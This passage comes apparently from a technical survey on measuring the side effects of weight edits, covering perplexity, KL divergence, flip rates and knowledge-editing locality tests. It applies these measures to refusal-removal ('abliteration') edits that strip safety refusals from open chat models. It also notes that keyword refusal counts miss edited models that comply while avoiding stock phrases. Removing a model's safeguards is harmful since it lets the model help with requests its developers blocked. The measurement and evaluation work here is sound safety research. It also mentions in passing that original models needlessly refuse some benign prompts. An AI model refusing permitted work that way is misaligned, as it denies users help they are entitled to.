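Perplexity is much better at finding models that have collapsed. The best evidence comes from knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a single fact, such as who owns a company. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that one such edit can make a model collapse. Testing every edited model on full benchmarks would have taken too long, so they looked for a quicker warning sign.

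To test whether perplexity could indicate lost capability, researchers used various edits to produce versions of three models at 23 levels of perplexity, from the original's level up to about 50,000. They then ran these versions on standard tasks. Higher perplexity generally went with lower scores, and the rank correlation was significant on every task.

They could then screen tens of thousands of edits using only 50 sentences for each. With one editing method and one collection of facts, they found 77 edits that each made GPT-2 XL collapse, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama-2 7B. In the worst case, GPT-J's perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61 percent to zero, and its score on a two-option test of physical common sense fell from 75 to 52 percent, roughly the score expected from guessing.

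They also made long series of edits to Llama-2 7B. The table shows scores in percent after 107 attempted edits with each method. "Hard" facts are those that caused a collapse in the earlier screening.

| Version of Llama-2 7B | Perplexity | Common sense | Last word | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.25 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
| ROME, ordinary facts | 37.5 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
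| MEMIT, ordinary facts | 99.8 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary facts | 2,170 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME, hard facts | 1.19 × 10¹¹ | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ROME and MEMIT rewrite facts directly in a model's weights. The perplexities are high even for the original model, probably because the test text consists of separate sentences, which provide little context.

Perplexity and damage increase together from the top row to the bottom. Perplexity is less informative in the second row, which resembles a typical refusal edit. There it rose by under 1 percent while the score on factual questions fell by 1.3 points, a drop that may be real or noise. A single number also can't show which abilities a model lost. In the MEMIT row, perplexity rose to somewhat less than three times its original value, while the model lost nearly all its ability to answer factual questions but kept much of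 its common sense.

Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity for spotting drastic changes, not for precise comparisons of ability. Their correlations support only the first use. A correlation across models with perplexities from 37 to 50,000 can be strong even if perplexity can't distinguish the abilities of two models at 37 and 38. Most published refusal edits fall within a similarly narrow range of perplexity.

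### How averaging hides damage

Most tokens in a text are easy to predict and have little bearing on whether the text is correct. The few that matter more include the result of a calculation, the name of a drug and the word "not". Suppose that the log-probability of each of 10 such tokens in a 1,000-token text falls by 2 nats and the other 990 stay the same. The mean loss rises by 20/1,000 = 0.02 nats, so perplexity rises by only 2 percent. But a fall of 2 nats divides a token's probability by 7.4. A correct digit that had a probability of 0.9 now has a probability of 0.12, so the model will usually write something else.

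If all 1,000 tokens had lost 0.02 nats each, perplexity would have risen by the same 2 percent. Each token's probability would have fallen by only 2 percent of its value, and hardly any answers would change. Perplexity can't distinguish these two edits. The rise of 0.007 nats that Wang and colleagues measured could likewise come from a small loss on every token or from a loss of 2 nats on three or four tokens in every thousand.

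The problem gets worse as texts get longer. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this for a broad class of language models using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model can copy some endlessly extendable string with complete certainty, it must copy other strings wrongly even though its mean loss on them approaches zero. Their experiments used a string of zeros and a second string that differed only in its last digit, which was a one. A model that expects another zero gets only that digit wrong, and the loss on it, divided by the length of the string, approaches zero as the string grows. They observed this trend in a small model trained for the task and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B.

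Perplexity can also move the wrong way, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that makes two-way choices, always with the same confidence c. If it is right a fraction a of the time, its mean loss is

L = −a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 85 percent of the time with 99 percent confidence has a loss of 0.70 and a perplexity of 2.01. A model that is right 80 percent of the time with 80 percent confidence has a loss of 0.50 and a perplexity of 1.65. An edit that turned the first model into the second would improve its perplexity but make it less accurate.

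Perplexity also does not measure how a model's mistakes affect the rest of its output, because each prediction in the test starts from the correct text so far. When the model writes an answer, a wrong token becomes part of the context for everything after it. The model may then follow a false step to a wrong conclusion, repeat itself or fail to stop.

### Evidence from compressed models

Compression is a good test of how much these weaknesses matter in practice. It shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning), and developers routinely check the result with perplexity. Compression and refusal removal alter the weights for different reasons, so the size of the losses from one can't be assumed for the other, but both raise the question of whether a small change in perplexity means a small change in ability.

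*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra et al., 2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks. Some were classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and others were mostly questions that required calculations using reports and tables. The uncompressed model had a Wikitext perplexity of 7.22 and averaged 65.4 on classification and 62.7 on numerical questions.

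| Compression method | Perplexity | Points lost, classification | Points lost, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant (quantization) | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ (quantization) | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ (quantization) | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN (quantization) | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda (pruning) | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Ranking the six methods by perplexity gives the right order for classification. On numerical questions, it gets the closest choice wrong, because GPTQ has lower perplexity than AWQ but loses more than three times as many points. GPTQ's perplexity is only 3.7 percent above the original model's, yet it loses 5.5 points. The pruned models also show what happens when a model has to continue from its own text. The most damaged one reached the length limit on about 45 percent of questions, usually with repetitive or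 wandering reasoning, while uncompressed models typically did so on fewer than 4 percent.

Removing refusal has produced a similar mismatch. In Arditi and colleagues' results, Qwen 7B scored 6.3 points lower on school mathematics after its loss on web text rose by 0.018 nats. Qwen 72B scored 0.8 points higher, even though its loss rose by 0.027 nats.

How well perplexity predicts a benchmark score depends partly on how the benchmark works. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) compared perplexity with accuracy across compressed Qwen and Gemma models. The correlation was 0.77 for HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, but only 0.20 for BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice score depends on which option the model ranks first, while perplexity depends on how probable the text is. If the log-probability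 of every option falls by 3 nats, the ranking and the score stay the same. If the right option falls from −10.0 to −10.1 and a wrong one rises from −10.2 to −10.0, the answer changes even though the log-probabilities have barely changed. Xu concludes that perplexity is a reliable proxy for accuracy only on tasks where the correlation is high.

Cross-perplexity, the original model's perplexity on text that the altered model wrote, seems more promising. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) tested compressed models on five tasks from a web-hosting company, including writing complete marketing emails, and found that cross-perplexity did track quality on these tasks. Unlike the usual test, it measures the altered model's own writing. Much of the damage in the study appeared only in written output, such as broken formatting and answers that ran on without end. A phrase repeated over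 and over is easy to predict, however, and may therefore score well. An evaluator should also count repetition loops, which the study found to track quality too.

### Which claim a stable perplexity supports

A stable perplexity is good evidence that an edit has not severely damaged the model, but it does not establish any of the four readings of "harmless". The edited model may produce different outputs, because gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. If half the tokens gain 0.5 nats and half lose 0.5, perplexity stays the same even though every prediction has changed. The model's scores may fall, as they did for the compressed models, and so may its best performance under skillful prompting. Changes on the tasks that the original model refused would not show up either, because ordinary text contains too little of that material to affect the average.

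If perplexity barely changes, this shows only that the edited model predicts ordinary text about as well, on average, as the original did. Inferring more than that is riskiest for a company that uses the edited model as a stand-in in dangerous-capability tests. A sharp rise in perplexity is reason enough for the company to discard the stand-in, but little or no change only justifies moving on to more demanding tests.

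## Divergence from the original model's outputs

To find out what an edit changed, an evaluator can compare the edited model's predictions with the original model's, rather than with a text as perplexity does. The evaluator runs both models on the same prompts and compares their predictions for each token, usually with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This comparison needs no answer key, and an improvement on one token can't cancel a loss on another.

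### Defining KL divergence

Let P be the original model's next-token distribution and Q the edited model's distribution after the same text. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In words, it is the log-probability that the edited model takes away, on average, from the tokens the original would have chosen. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

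Suppose the original model opens its answer to a recipe request with "Sure" 70 percent of the time, "The" 20 percent and "Sorry" 10 percent. The edited model's figures are 75, 20 and 5 percent. The three terms of the sum are −0.048, 0 and 0.069, so the KL divergence is 0.021 nats.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) gives a reason to report KL divergence alongside perplexity. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that compressed and uncompressed models assigned to each token of some Wikipedia text. The differences looked like symmetric noise, which raises KL divergence but leaves perplexity unchanged.

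KL divergence depends on which model comes first. For example, if the original model gives an opening a probability of 0.01, the edited model gives it 0.20, and both give the remaining probability to the same alternative, the KL is 0.18 nats with the original first. It is 0.43 nats with the edited model first. Dutta and colleagues put the original first and *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) puts the edited model first, so their figures are not comparable.

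### First token or whole answer

First-token KL compares the two models only at the first token of the answer and averages the result over a set of benign prompts. It takes little compute because neither model has to generate a full answer. Refusals usually begin at the first token, so the metric also shows whether the edited model opens ordinary answers differently. It does not measure divergence in the rest of the answer.

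Teacher-forced divergence, the rise in loss on answers that the original model wrote, covers the whole answer. For N tokens,

D = (1/N) × Σ [ln P(token i) − ln Q(token i)].

The edited model's perplexity on these answers is exp(D) times the original's.

D estimates KL only if the original model sampled its answers from its own distribution. Often it picks the most likely token at every step instead, and D then depends only on that token's probabilities. In the recipe example, the probability of the most likely token, "Sure", rises from 0.70 to 0.75, so D is −0.069 although the KL is 0.021. An edit that makes a model more confident in its original choices can therefore look better than no edit.

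A third option is to compute the full KL at every position. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) did this over 50 tokens on 100 harmless prompts, keeping only the 100 most likely tokens at each position to save memory. Truncating the vocabulary probably introduces little error if the calculation groups the remaining tokens together. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, kept 64 tokens and grouped the rest, and found that the full-vocabulary KL was typically only 0.3 percent higher.

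Because so many versions of KL are in use, a figure means little unless the version is specified. *Willing but Unable* (2026) reports values of 1.39 to 1.57 nats for three edited programming models and counts them as a sign of preserved capability, partly because they are similar across model sizes. But similar values show only that the edit disturbed the three models about equally. The other evidence was that the models' code was valid, compiled and kept the structure of the input file, but the study did not run unit tests to check that the code worked. In Young's study of refusal removal, an edit qualified only if its KL was at most 0.1.

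### What a small KL guarantees

Some of the meaning of a KL value is mathematical and holds for any pair of models. The total variation between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|.

It is also the largest difference in probability that the two models can assign to any outcome or group of outcomes. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits it:

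TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

A KL of 0.1 nats limits the change in any answer's probability to √0.05, or about 0.22, but a change within that limit can still make the model's most likely answer wrong. For example, if the probability of answering a yes-or-no question correctly falls from 0.60 in the original model to 0.38 in the edited model, the KL is 0.099 nats, and the edited model is more likely to answer incorrectly.

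Published KL divergences are averages over prompts, so they guarantee less about any one prompt. An average of 0.1 nats over 100 prompts could mean 0.1 on each, or zero on 95 of them and 2 on the other five. At 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality only limits the total variation distance to 1, which is already its maximum. Evaluators should therefore report the largest values as well as the mean.

Pinsker's bound on how far a probability can shift gets looser as answers get longer. By the chain rule, the KL between two models' distributions over whole answers is the sum of the expected KL at each position, averaged over text the original model wrote. At 0.05 nats per token, the sum reaches 2 nats after 40 tokens. The bound is then 1, which is uninformative because no probability can shift by more than 1. For a 200-token answer, the sum is 10 nats and the bound is √5, or about 2.24.

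By the same calculation, guaranteeing a shift of at most 0.05 over 200-token answers requires a KL below 0.000025 nats per token. The smallest teacher-forced divergence among Young's edited models was 0.004, which is 160 times as large. Teacher-forced divergence isn't identical to the KL in this calculation, but no edit in that study comes near such a guarantee. First-token KL is only the first of the 200 terms and doesn't limit the others.

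The lack of a guarantee isn't evidence of damage, though. All 10 nats could come from rewording, for example if the edited model writes "Start by heating the oven" where the original wrote "Preheat the oven". A large whole-answer KL means that the two models' outputs differ, but their scores could still be the same.

These limits hold only for the prompts measured. A low KL on recipes and emails does not guarantee a low KL on Polish translation or code. A successful removal must produce a large KL on requests that the original model refused, because the modified model no longer refuses them. Evaluators therefore measure KL on unrelated prompts, as knowledge-editing researchers do to score specificity.

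### Testing both measures against benchmarks

Young's study has the most useful data on whether low divergence goes with preserved ability in practice. It covers ten open chat models with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters, in five pairs of an older and a newer release. Young applied four or five removal methods to each model, which gave 42 edited models. For each edited model, Young searched through about 100 candidate edits, considered only those with a first-token KL divergence of 0.1 or less on 100 harmless prompts, and kept the one that left the fewest refusals.

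Young then measured teacher-forced divergence on the originals' answers to 350 other benign prompts and ran five benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (1,000 questions);
- GSM8K, school mathematics (500 questions);
- IFEval, instructions that software can check, such as a required format (541 prompts);
- HumanEval, short programming tasks (164);
- MBPP, basic Python programming (500 tasks).

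The edited models' average scores across the five benchmarks changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points, and 37 of the 42 models changed by less than 2 points. The standard error of a single benchmark score was 0.7 to 3.9 points, so much of this variation could be noise.

First-token KL did not predict which edits reduced capability. Across 56 edited models (the 42 plus 14 control and repeat edits), its rank correlation with the change in capability was −0.03 (95 percent interval −0.29 to +0.24). The correlation for teacher-forced divergence was −0.48 (−0.66 to −0.24), so models that diverged more from their originals by this measure tended to lose more capability. Among the 42 alone, the correlations were +0.08 for first-token KL and −0.39 for teacher-forced divergence.

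The first result covers only low-KL edits, because Young had already discarded every candidate with a KL above 0.1. Among those edits, a lower KL was not a sign of less damage, but a correlation is hard to detect within so narrow a range. The data don't show that a KL of 3 would be harmless. The correlation of −0.48 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank, so teacher-forced divergence is a better warning sign but a poor substitute for benchmarks.

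The clearest case is Gemma-4-31B, which Young edited in five ways. The table lists the edits in order of first-token KL, with changes given in points. The original model refused 89 percent of the harmful test requests.

| Edit | First-token KL | Teacher-forced divergence | Refusals left (%) | Mean change | MMLU-Pro | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.055 | 0.026 | 68 | −2.8 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
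| Control | 0.061 | 0.128 | 21 | −21.4 | −9.7 | −53.0 |
| B | 0.069 | 0.007 | 40 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.8 |
| C | 0.085 | 0.279 | 1 | −2.2 | −0.4 | −6.7 |
| D | 0.093 | 0.042 | 90 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −2.4 |

The control is a variant of edit B that corrects for one feature of Gemma's architecture. Its first-token KL was slightly lower than B's, and was still only 0.065 when Young measured the finished model again. But its HumanEval score fell from 92.7 to 39.7 percent, MBPP fell by 33.6 points, and IFEval fell by 10.4 points. Judging from the mean, GSM8K changed by less than a point. An evaluator who relied on first-token KL and GSM8K would therefore have missed the large loss in programming ability.

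Teacher-forced divergence does separate these two edits, at 0.128 for the control and 0.007 for B. But edit C moved more than twice as far from the original as the control did and lost only 2.2 points. The largest mean loss among the 42 was 4.2 points, for an OLMo-2 model with a middling divergence of 0.055.

A high divergence may partly reflect the intended effect of the edit. The original models refused between 4 and 22 percent of the 350 benign prompts, and the edited models refused at most 7 percent. When the original model needlessly refuses, an edited model that no longer refuses assigns that refusal a low probability, which raises the divergence without any loss of ability. Scoring refusals separately from other answers would remove this problem.

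Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published. Four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same original model. These four diverged more, at 0.085 to 0.151 compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for Young's best edits, but lost less than a point on average. The limit on divergence kept Young's edits weaker than some already in circulation, so a strict limit may be unrealistic for estimating what a misuser would have.

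### When the reported number also selected the edit

People who publish an edited model often report its first-token KL as evidence that the edit is clean, but this is weak evidence if they also used that number to choose the edit.

When many candidate edits are compared, the lowest measured KL is partly due to luck. Suppose 100 candidate edits all have a true KL of 0.10, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the 100 measurements will be about 0.05, even though that edit is no better than the others. Measuring that edit again on new prompts corrects this.

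A search can also damage anything that the number it minimizes doesn't measure, and testing on new prompts doesn't correct this. For example, a search that penalizes changes to the first token can accept an edit that ruins the hundredth. The Gemma control had passed such a search. Young's selection rule required a measured KL of at most 0.1, so a selected edit's low KL is not separate evidence that it did little harm. The same problem affects combined scores, such as the "efficiency" in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, which is the reduction in refusals divided by the KL. If an edit was chosen for having the best ratio, other evidence is needed to show that it did no harm.

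The count of remaining refusals has the same problem. Young's search counted an answer as a refusal if its first 100 tokens contained any of 33 stock phrases. Minimizing this count favors models that avoid the phrases, whether or not they comply. Young therefore expected the count to miss refusals that WildGuard, a model trained to judge such answers, would detect.

Over the 42 edited models, the keyword count of refusals was on average only 0.5 points higher than the judge's on new prompts, but the two typically differed by 7 points for an individual model. By the judge's standard, the keyword count was significantly too high for 14 models and significantly too low for 11. When the count covered the full answer, up to 512 tokens, it exceeded the judge's by 8.4 points. Most of the extra matches were warnings and disclaimers, such as a remark that something is illegal, in answers that otherwise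 complied. For edit C of Gemma-4-31B, the refusal rate was 22.3 percent by keywords in the full answers and 0.6 percent by the judge.

Editing also made the two methods agree less. On the full answers, their agreement was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two judge models still agreed at 0.82 after editing, but they may share errors, and no human checked the labels. Young suggests having people label a sample of the disputed answers. A hundred labeled answers per pair of models would be enough to estimate an error rate near 10 percent to within about 6 percentage points.

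If the refusal count is wrong, the evaluator attributes the measured capability loss to the wrong level of refusal removal. The selection prompts were especially misleading for the smallest pair of models. With one method, the keyword count of refusals on those prompts fell from 55 for the older model to 30 for the newer one, while the judged refusal rate on new prompts rose from 21 to 55 percent. The other four methods also gave opposite trends on the two sets of prompts, and repeated runs of the same search differed considerably.

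Young also found a software error when repeating the measurements. Five edited Gemma-2 models seemed to have a KL divergence of 0.40 to 0.49, although their earlier values had all been below 0.1. The software had loaded the original and edited models with different attention routines. With matching routines and the same weights, the values fell to between 0.07 and 0.11. A simple check for such errors is to run a second copy of the original model through the procedure for edited models, which should give a divergence of almost zero.

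### Flips

Divergence in nats is hard to interpret. For tests with right and wrong answers, Dutta and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, the share of items that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse, which they call flips. If 60 of 1,000 answers change from correct to incorrect and 55 change from incorrect to correct, accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points, and the flip rate is 11.5 percent.

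"Accuracy Is Not All You Need" (2024) introduced flips, the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, to compare compressed models with their originals. Across six ways of storing weights less precisely and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model's, but as many as 13.6 percent of answers flipped. On GSM8K, where one wrong step can spoil the result, two of the methods flipped 12 to 30 percent of answers. The measure leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the count by 20 to 40 percent on multiple-choice tests.

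Gains nearly balance losses, even though a random disturbance ought to break more right answers than it fixes. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama-2 70B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0 percent of this model's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

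Suppose a model with those rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It then gets 30 of those wrong and changes 53 of its 400 wrong answers. If 20 of those 53 become right, accuracy falls by 1 point, while 5 percent of all answers switch between right and wrong.

Flips and KL give similar rankings of how much each model changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU. Models with more flips also gave worse answers in a test of open-ended conversation judged by GPT-4, although their benchmark accuracy had barely changed. This is the best argument for counting flips after a safety-removing intervention, since the model may have changed just as much even if its score is stable. One of Young's edited Qwen models solved 147 of 164 HumanEval tasks, the same number as its original. There could have been no flips, or as many as 17 gains and 17 losses, a flip rate of 21 percent.

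The flip rate measures how often the outputs differ, so a high rate doesn't by itself show lost ability. Many flips occur on questions where the model was close to guessing, and swapping one guess for another doesn't make it less capable. The flip rate also needs a baseline, because some choices are so close that a trivial change in the computation can reverse them. In Felicio's data, a median of 1.2 percent of tokens had an exact tie for first place at the usual numerical precision. Evaluators can get a baseline by running the original model twice under slightly different conditions, such as another batch size, and counting the flips between those runs.

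Felicio tested the link between divergence and changed choices on a much larger scale, with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. A flip here means that the model's most likely next token changed, whether or not the change made an answer wrong. The share of tokens that flipped was close to the total variation, with a typical ratio of 1.05. Its relationship to KL was less direct. The share grew roughly with the square root of KL, multiplied by a factor that ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. A KL of 0.04 nats per token could therefore correspond to anywhere from 3 to 11 percent of tokens flipping.

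The number of changed tokens grows with the square root of KL because a small shift in the logits moves the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, while KL grows with the square of the shift. Cutting KL from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore reduces the number of changed tokens only about threefold. Felicio studied compression and random noise but not refusal removal, which might disturb some kinds of token more than others. Converting another study's KL into a number of changed tokens is unreliable. An evaluator with access to both models can instead report the total variation or count the tokens that changed.

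## Specificity and locality tests from knowledge editing

KL divergence and flips measure how much an edit changed a model's outputs, but some of that change is intended. Knowledge-editing researchers have the same problem, because an edit should change the target fact and nothing else. They test these two requirements separately. Critics have found several faults in these tests that an evaluator of refusal removal could easily repeat.

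### One changed fact and three scores

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the editing method ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In one demonstration, they edited GPT-2 XL to give medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field. They chose false facts because a model is unlikely to have learned them in training, so the new answer must come from the edit.

Researchers give such an edit three scores:

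- Efficacy is the success rate on the edited statement itself. The model should complete "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine".
- Generalization is the success rate on other wordings, such as "Pierre Curie's expertise is in the field of".
- Specificity, also called locality, is the degree to which unrelated behavior stays the same. Changing Curie's field should not change that of Robert Millikan, another physicist.

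After edits with two older methods, GPT-2 XL wrote that Millikan worked in medicine too. After the ROME edit, the model called him an astronomer, as it had before any editing. That answer is wrong, but the edit didn't cause the error, so it shouldn't count against the edit's specificity.

### Three formulas for specificity

Let f(x) be the original model's answer to a prompt x, f′(x) the edited model's answer, and P′ the edited model's probabilities. The simplest score is accuracy on unrelated questions:

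accuracy = share of unrelated questions where f′(x) = the correct answer.

Meng and colleagues computed this on ZsRE, a collection of factual questions. They also built a harder test, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to insert. Each statement comes with neighborhood prompts, which are prompts close to the edited fact on which nothing should change. They concern other subjects for which the old answer is true, so the neighbors of Pierre Curie are other physicists. The score is

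neighborhood score = share of neighborhood prompts where P′(old answer) > P′(new answer).

For the Curie edit, the old answer is "physics" and the new one is "medicine". The neighborhood magnitude is the average of P′(old answer) − P′(new answer), and it also shows how narrowly the model passed or failed.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, define locality without an answer key:

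agreement = share of out-of-scope prompts where f′(x) = f(x).

Out-of-scope prompts are those that the edit should not affect. Nobody can test them all, so evaluators fix a sample in advance, and some choose prompts that closely resemble the edited one.

These scores can give different results for the same prompt. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 0.50 to astronomy as Millikan's field, 0.04 to physics and 0.01 to medicine. After the edit, it assigns 0.50 to chemistry, 0.04 to physics and 0.03 to medicine. The prompt passes the neighborhood test because physics is still more likely than medicine. It fails the agreement test because the top answer has changed. Accuracy stays the same because both models' top answers are wrong.

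Meng and colleagues found that the choice of prompts matters a lot. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL, in percent. The last column is from ZsRE and the others are from CounterFact. KE and MEND use a second network to predict the weight changes.

| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Neighborhood score | Accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 24.2 |
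| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 23.4 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 24.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 24.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 24.2 |

Accuracy on unrelated questions hardly differs between the versions, and KE scores above the original model. On neighborhood prompts, however, KE scores 47 points below the original. Meng and colleagues judged the ZsRE score a poor detector of damage because the unrelated questions come from a huge range of possible facts, while an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects.

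Good specificity did not guarantee fluent text either. When fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, they tended to find the ROME texts less fluent. The automatic measures had not shown this loss.

### Harder neighborhood prompts

ROME's neighborhood score was within 3 points of the original model's, but the prompts were still too easy. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited a smaller GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Ordinary neighborhood prompts don't mention the edited subject, so they can't reveal this kind of error.

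The harder test, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement before each neighborhood prompt. For example, the prompt first states the edited fact, that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and then asks for Montesquieu's native language. The table shows neighborhood scores for GPT-J in percent.

| Version | Standard prompts | Harder prompts | Gap to original, standard | Gap to original, harder |
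|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83 | 63 | – | – |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 4 | 9 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 4 | 30 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 1 | 23 |

Of the three methods, MEMIT looked the most specific on the standard prompts, and constrained fine-tuning looked the most specific on the harder ones. The original model's score also fell by 20 points on the harder prompts, possibly because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. An evaluator who tested only the edited models would have wrongly attributed that part of the drop to the edits.

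Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions on these prompts. The neighborhood score depends only on the old and new answers, so it misses changes to other words, such as "Vatican", which the Louvre edit also made more likely. On GPT-J, the harder prompts raised the divergence about 11-fold for MEMIT, 5-fold for ROME and 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning. The published values are too small to be in nats, so only the ratios are informative.

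The equivalent test for refusal removal is to give the model a harmless task after a harmful topic has come up in the same conversation. An edited model might write a good soup recipe when that is the only request, but a worse one after a question about poisons.

### Damage and errors that locality tests missed

Even hard neighborhood prompts test only facts. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to three models and tested them on eight other tasks, including school mathematics, dialogue summarization and sentiment classification. Scores usually fluctuated and drifted downward as edits accumulated, but with one method, a single edit to less than 1 percent of LLaMA-1 7B's parameters brought its scores on all eight tasks close to zero. The Butterfly Effect study found similar collapses.

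Gu and colleagues avoided some of this damage by discarding the relatively small weight changes in each edit. This kept over 94 percent of the editing performance and preserved more general ability on most tasks, so the discarded changes had contributed much more to the damage than to learning the new fact.

Evaluators also missed errors because of how they scored answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), from the same group as the Butterfly Effect study, edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions. The success rate was about 96 percent on the field's usual tests, but with ordinary question answering it averaged 38.5 percent over six methods for Llama-2 7B.

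Two features of the usual tests caused most of the difference. One is teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct answer so far, as in a perplexity test. The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Llama-3 8B instead generated text until it stopped on its own, the success rate of one fine-tuning method fell from 100 to 20.2 percent, and ROME's fell from 95.4 to 47.8 percent. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, correctly wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name.

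The stricter scoring also lowered locality. For single edits to Llama-3 8B, it reduced locality on unrelated questions from 91.7 to 61.0 percent for fine-tuning, but only from 98.2 to 92.0 percent for ROME. After 1,000 sequential edits, locality averaged 21.3 percent across all methods and models.

The GRACE method stores corrections outside the model's weights and applies them only when a prompt is close enough to an edited one. After those 1,000 edits, it had 100 percent locality but a success rate of about 2 percent. Evaluations should therefore report efficacy alongside locality, just as they should report residual refusal alongside capability cost.

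GRACE's perfect score also depended on the choice of questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, tested locality with other questions about the same subject. If an edit corrected the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, they asked who its chief executive was. They measured how often the model gave the same answer as before the edit. On Llama-2 7B, GRACE came last of seven methods. Five of the seven scored below 40 percent on both Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. The rankings differed between models, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

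### Three objections to answer keys

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, question the use of predefined answers in specificity tests. An edit is specific if it leaves the model's behavior as it was, they argue, so the reference should be the original model. They make three objections to the usual scores:

- A predefined answer may not describe the original model's behavior. The model may not know the answer, or may word it differently, as when it writes "MIT" and the key has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".
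- Common phrases can score well whatever the question is. Once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", a model will find "Institute of Technology" likely even if it knows nothing about the person in the question. This affects both teacher-forced accuracy and comparisons of old and new answers.
- Right-or-wrong scoring reduces a continuous change to a yes or no. Exact matching is so strict that nearly every model scores badly, while a comparison of two answers is so lenient that large changes can go unnoticed.

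To see how common these problems are, they asked an unedited Llama-3 8B 2,000 questions from each of two datasets. GPT-5 nano judged whether each answer was consistent with the answer key. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Questions | Share of dataset | Exact match | Tokens correct under teacher forcing | Old answer likelier than new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, consistent | 33 | 0.5 | 40.6 | – |
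| ZsRE, inconsistent | 67 | 0.0 | 37.6 | – |
| CounterFact, consistent | 51 | 35.7 | – | 97.6 |
| CounterFact, inconsistent | 49 | 0.0 | – | 81.2 |

Only 33 percent of the ZsRE questions had answers consistent with the model's existing knowledge. The rest can't show that an edit destroyed knowledge, because the model hadn't demonstrated that knowledge before the edit. Teacher-forced accuracy was only 3 points lower on those questions, so it measures something other than knowledge of the answer.

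The model also passed the comparison of old and new answers on 81.2 percent of the CounterFact questions that it got wrong. Common phrases may explain some of this, but not necessarily all, because a model that can't name someone's employer may still know enough to prefer the right one to a particular wrong one. The 33 percent figure is approximate, since it depends on a single judge model.

### Agreement with the original model

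As an alternative, Liu and colleagues compare the two models' next-token distributions at the end of each question. They use KL divergence and a simpler score:

top-k agreement = (number of tokens among the k likeliest in both models) / k.

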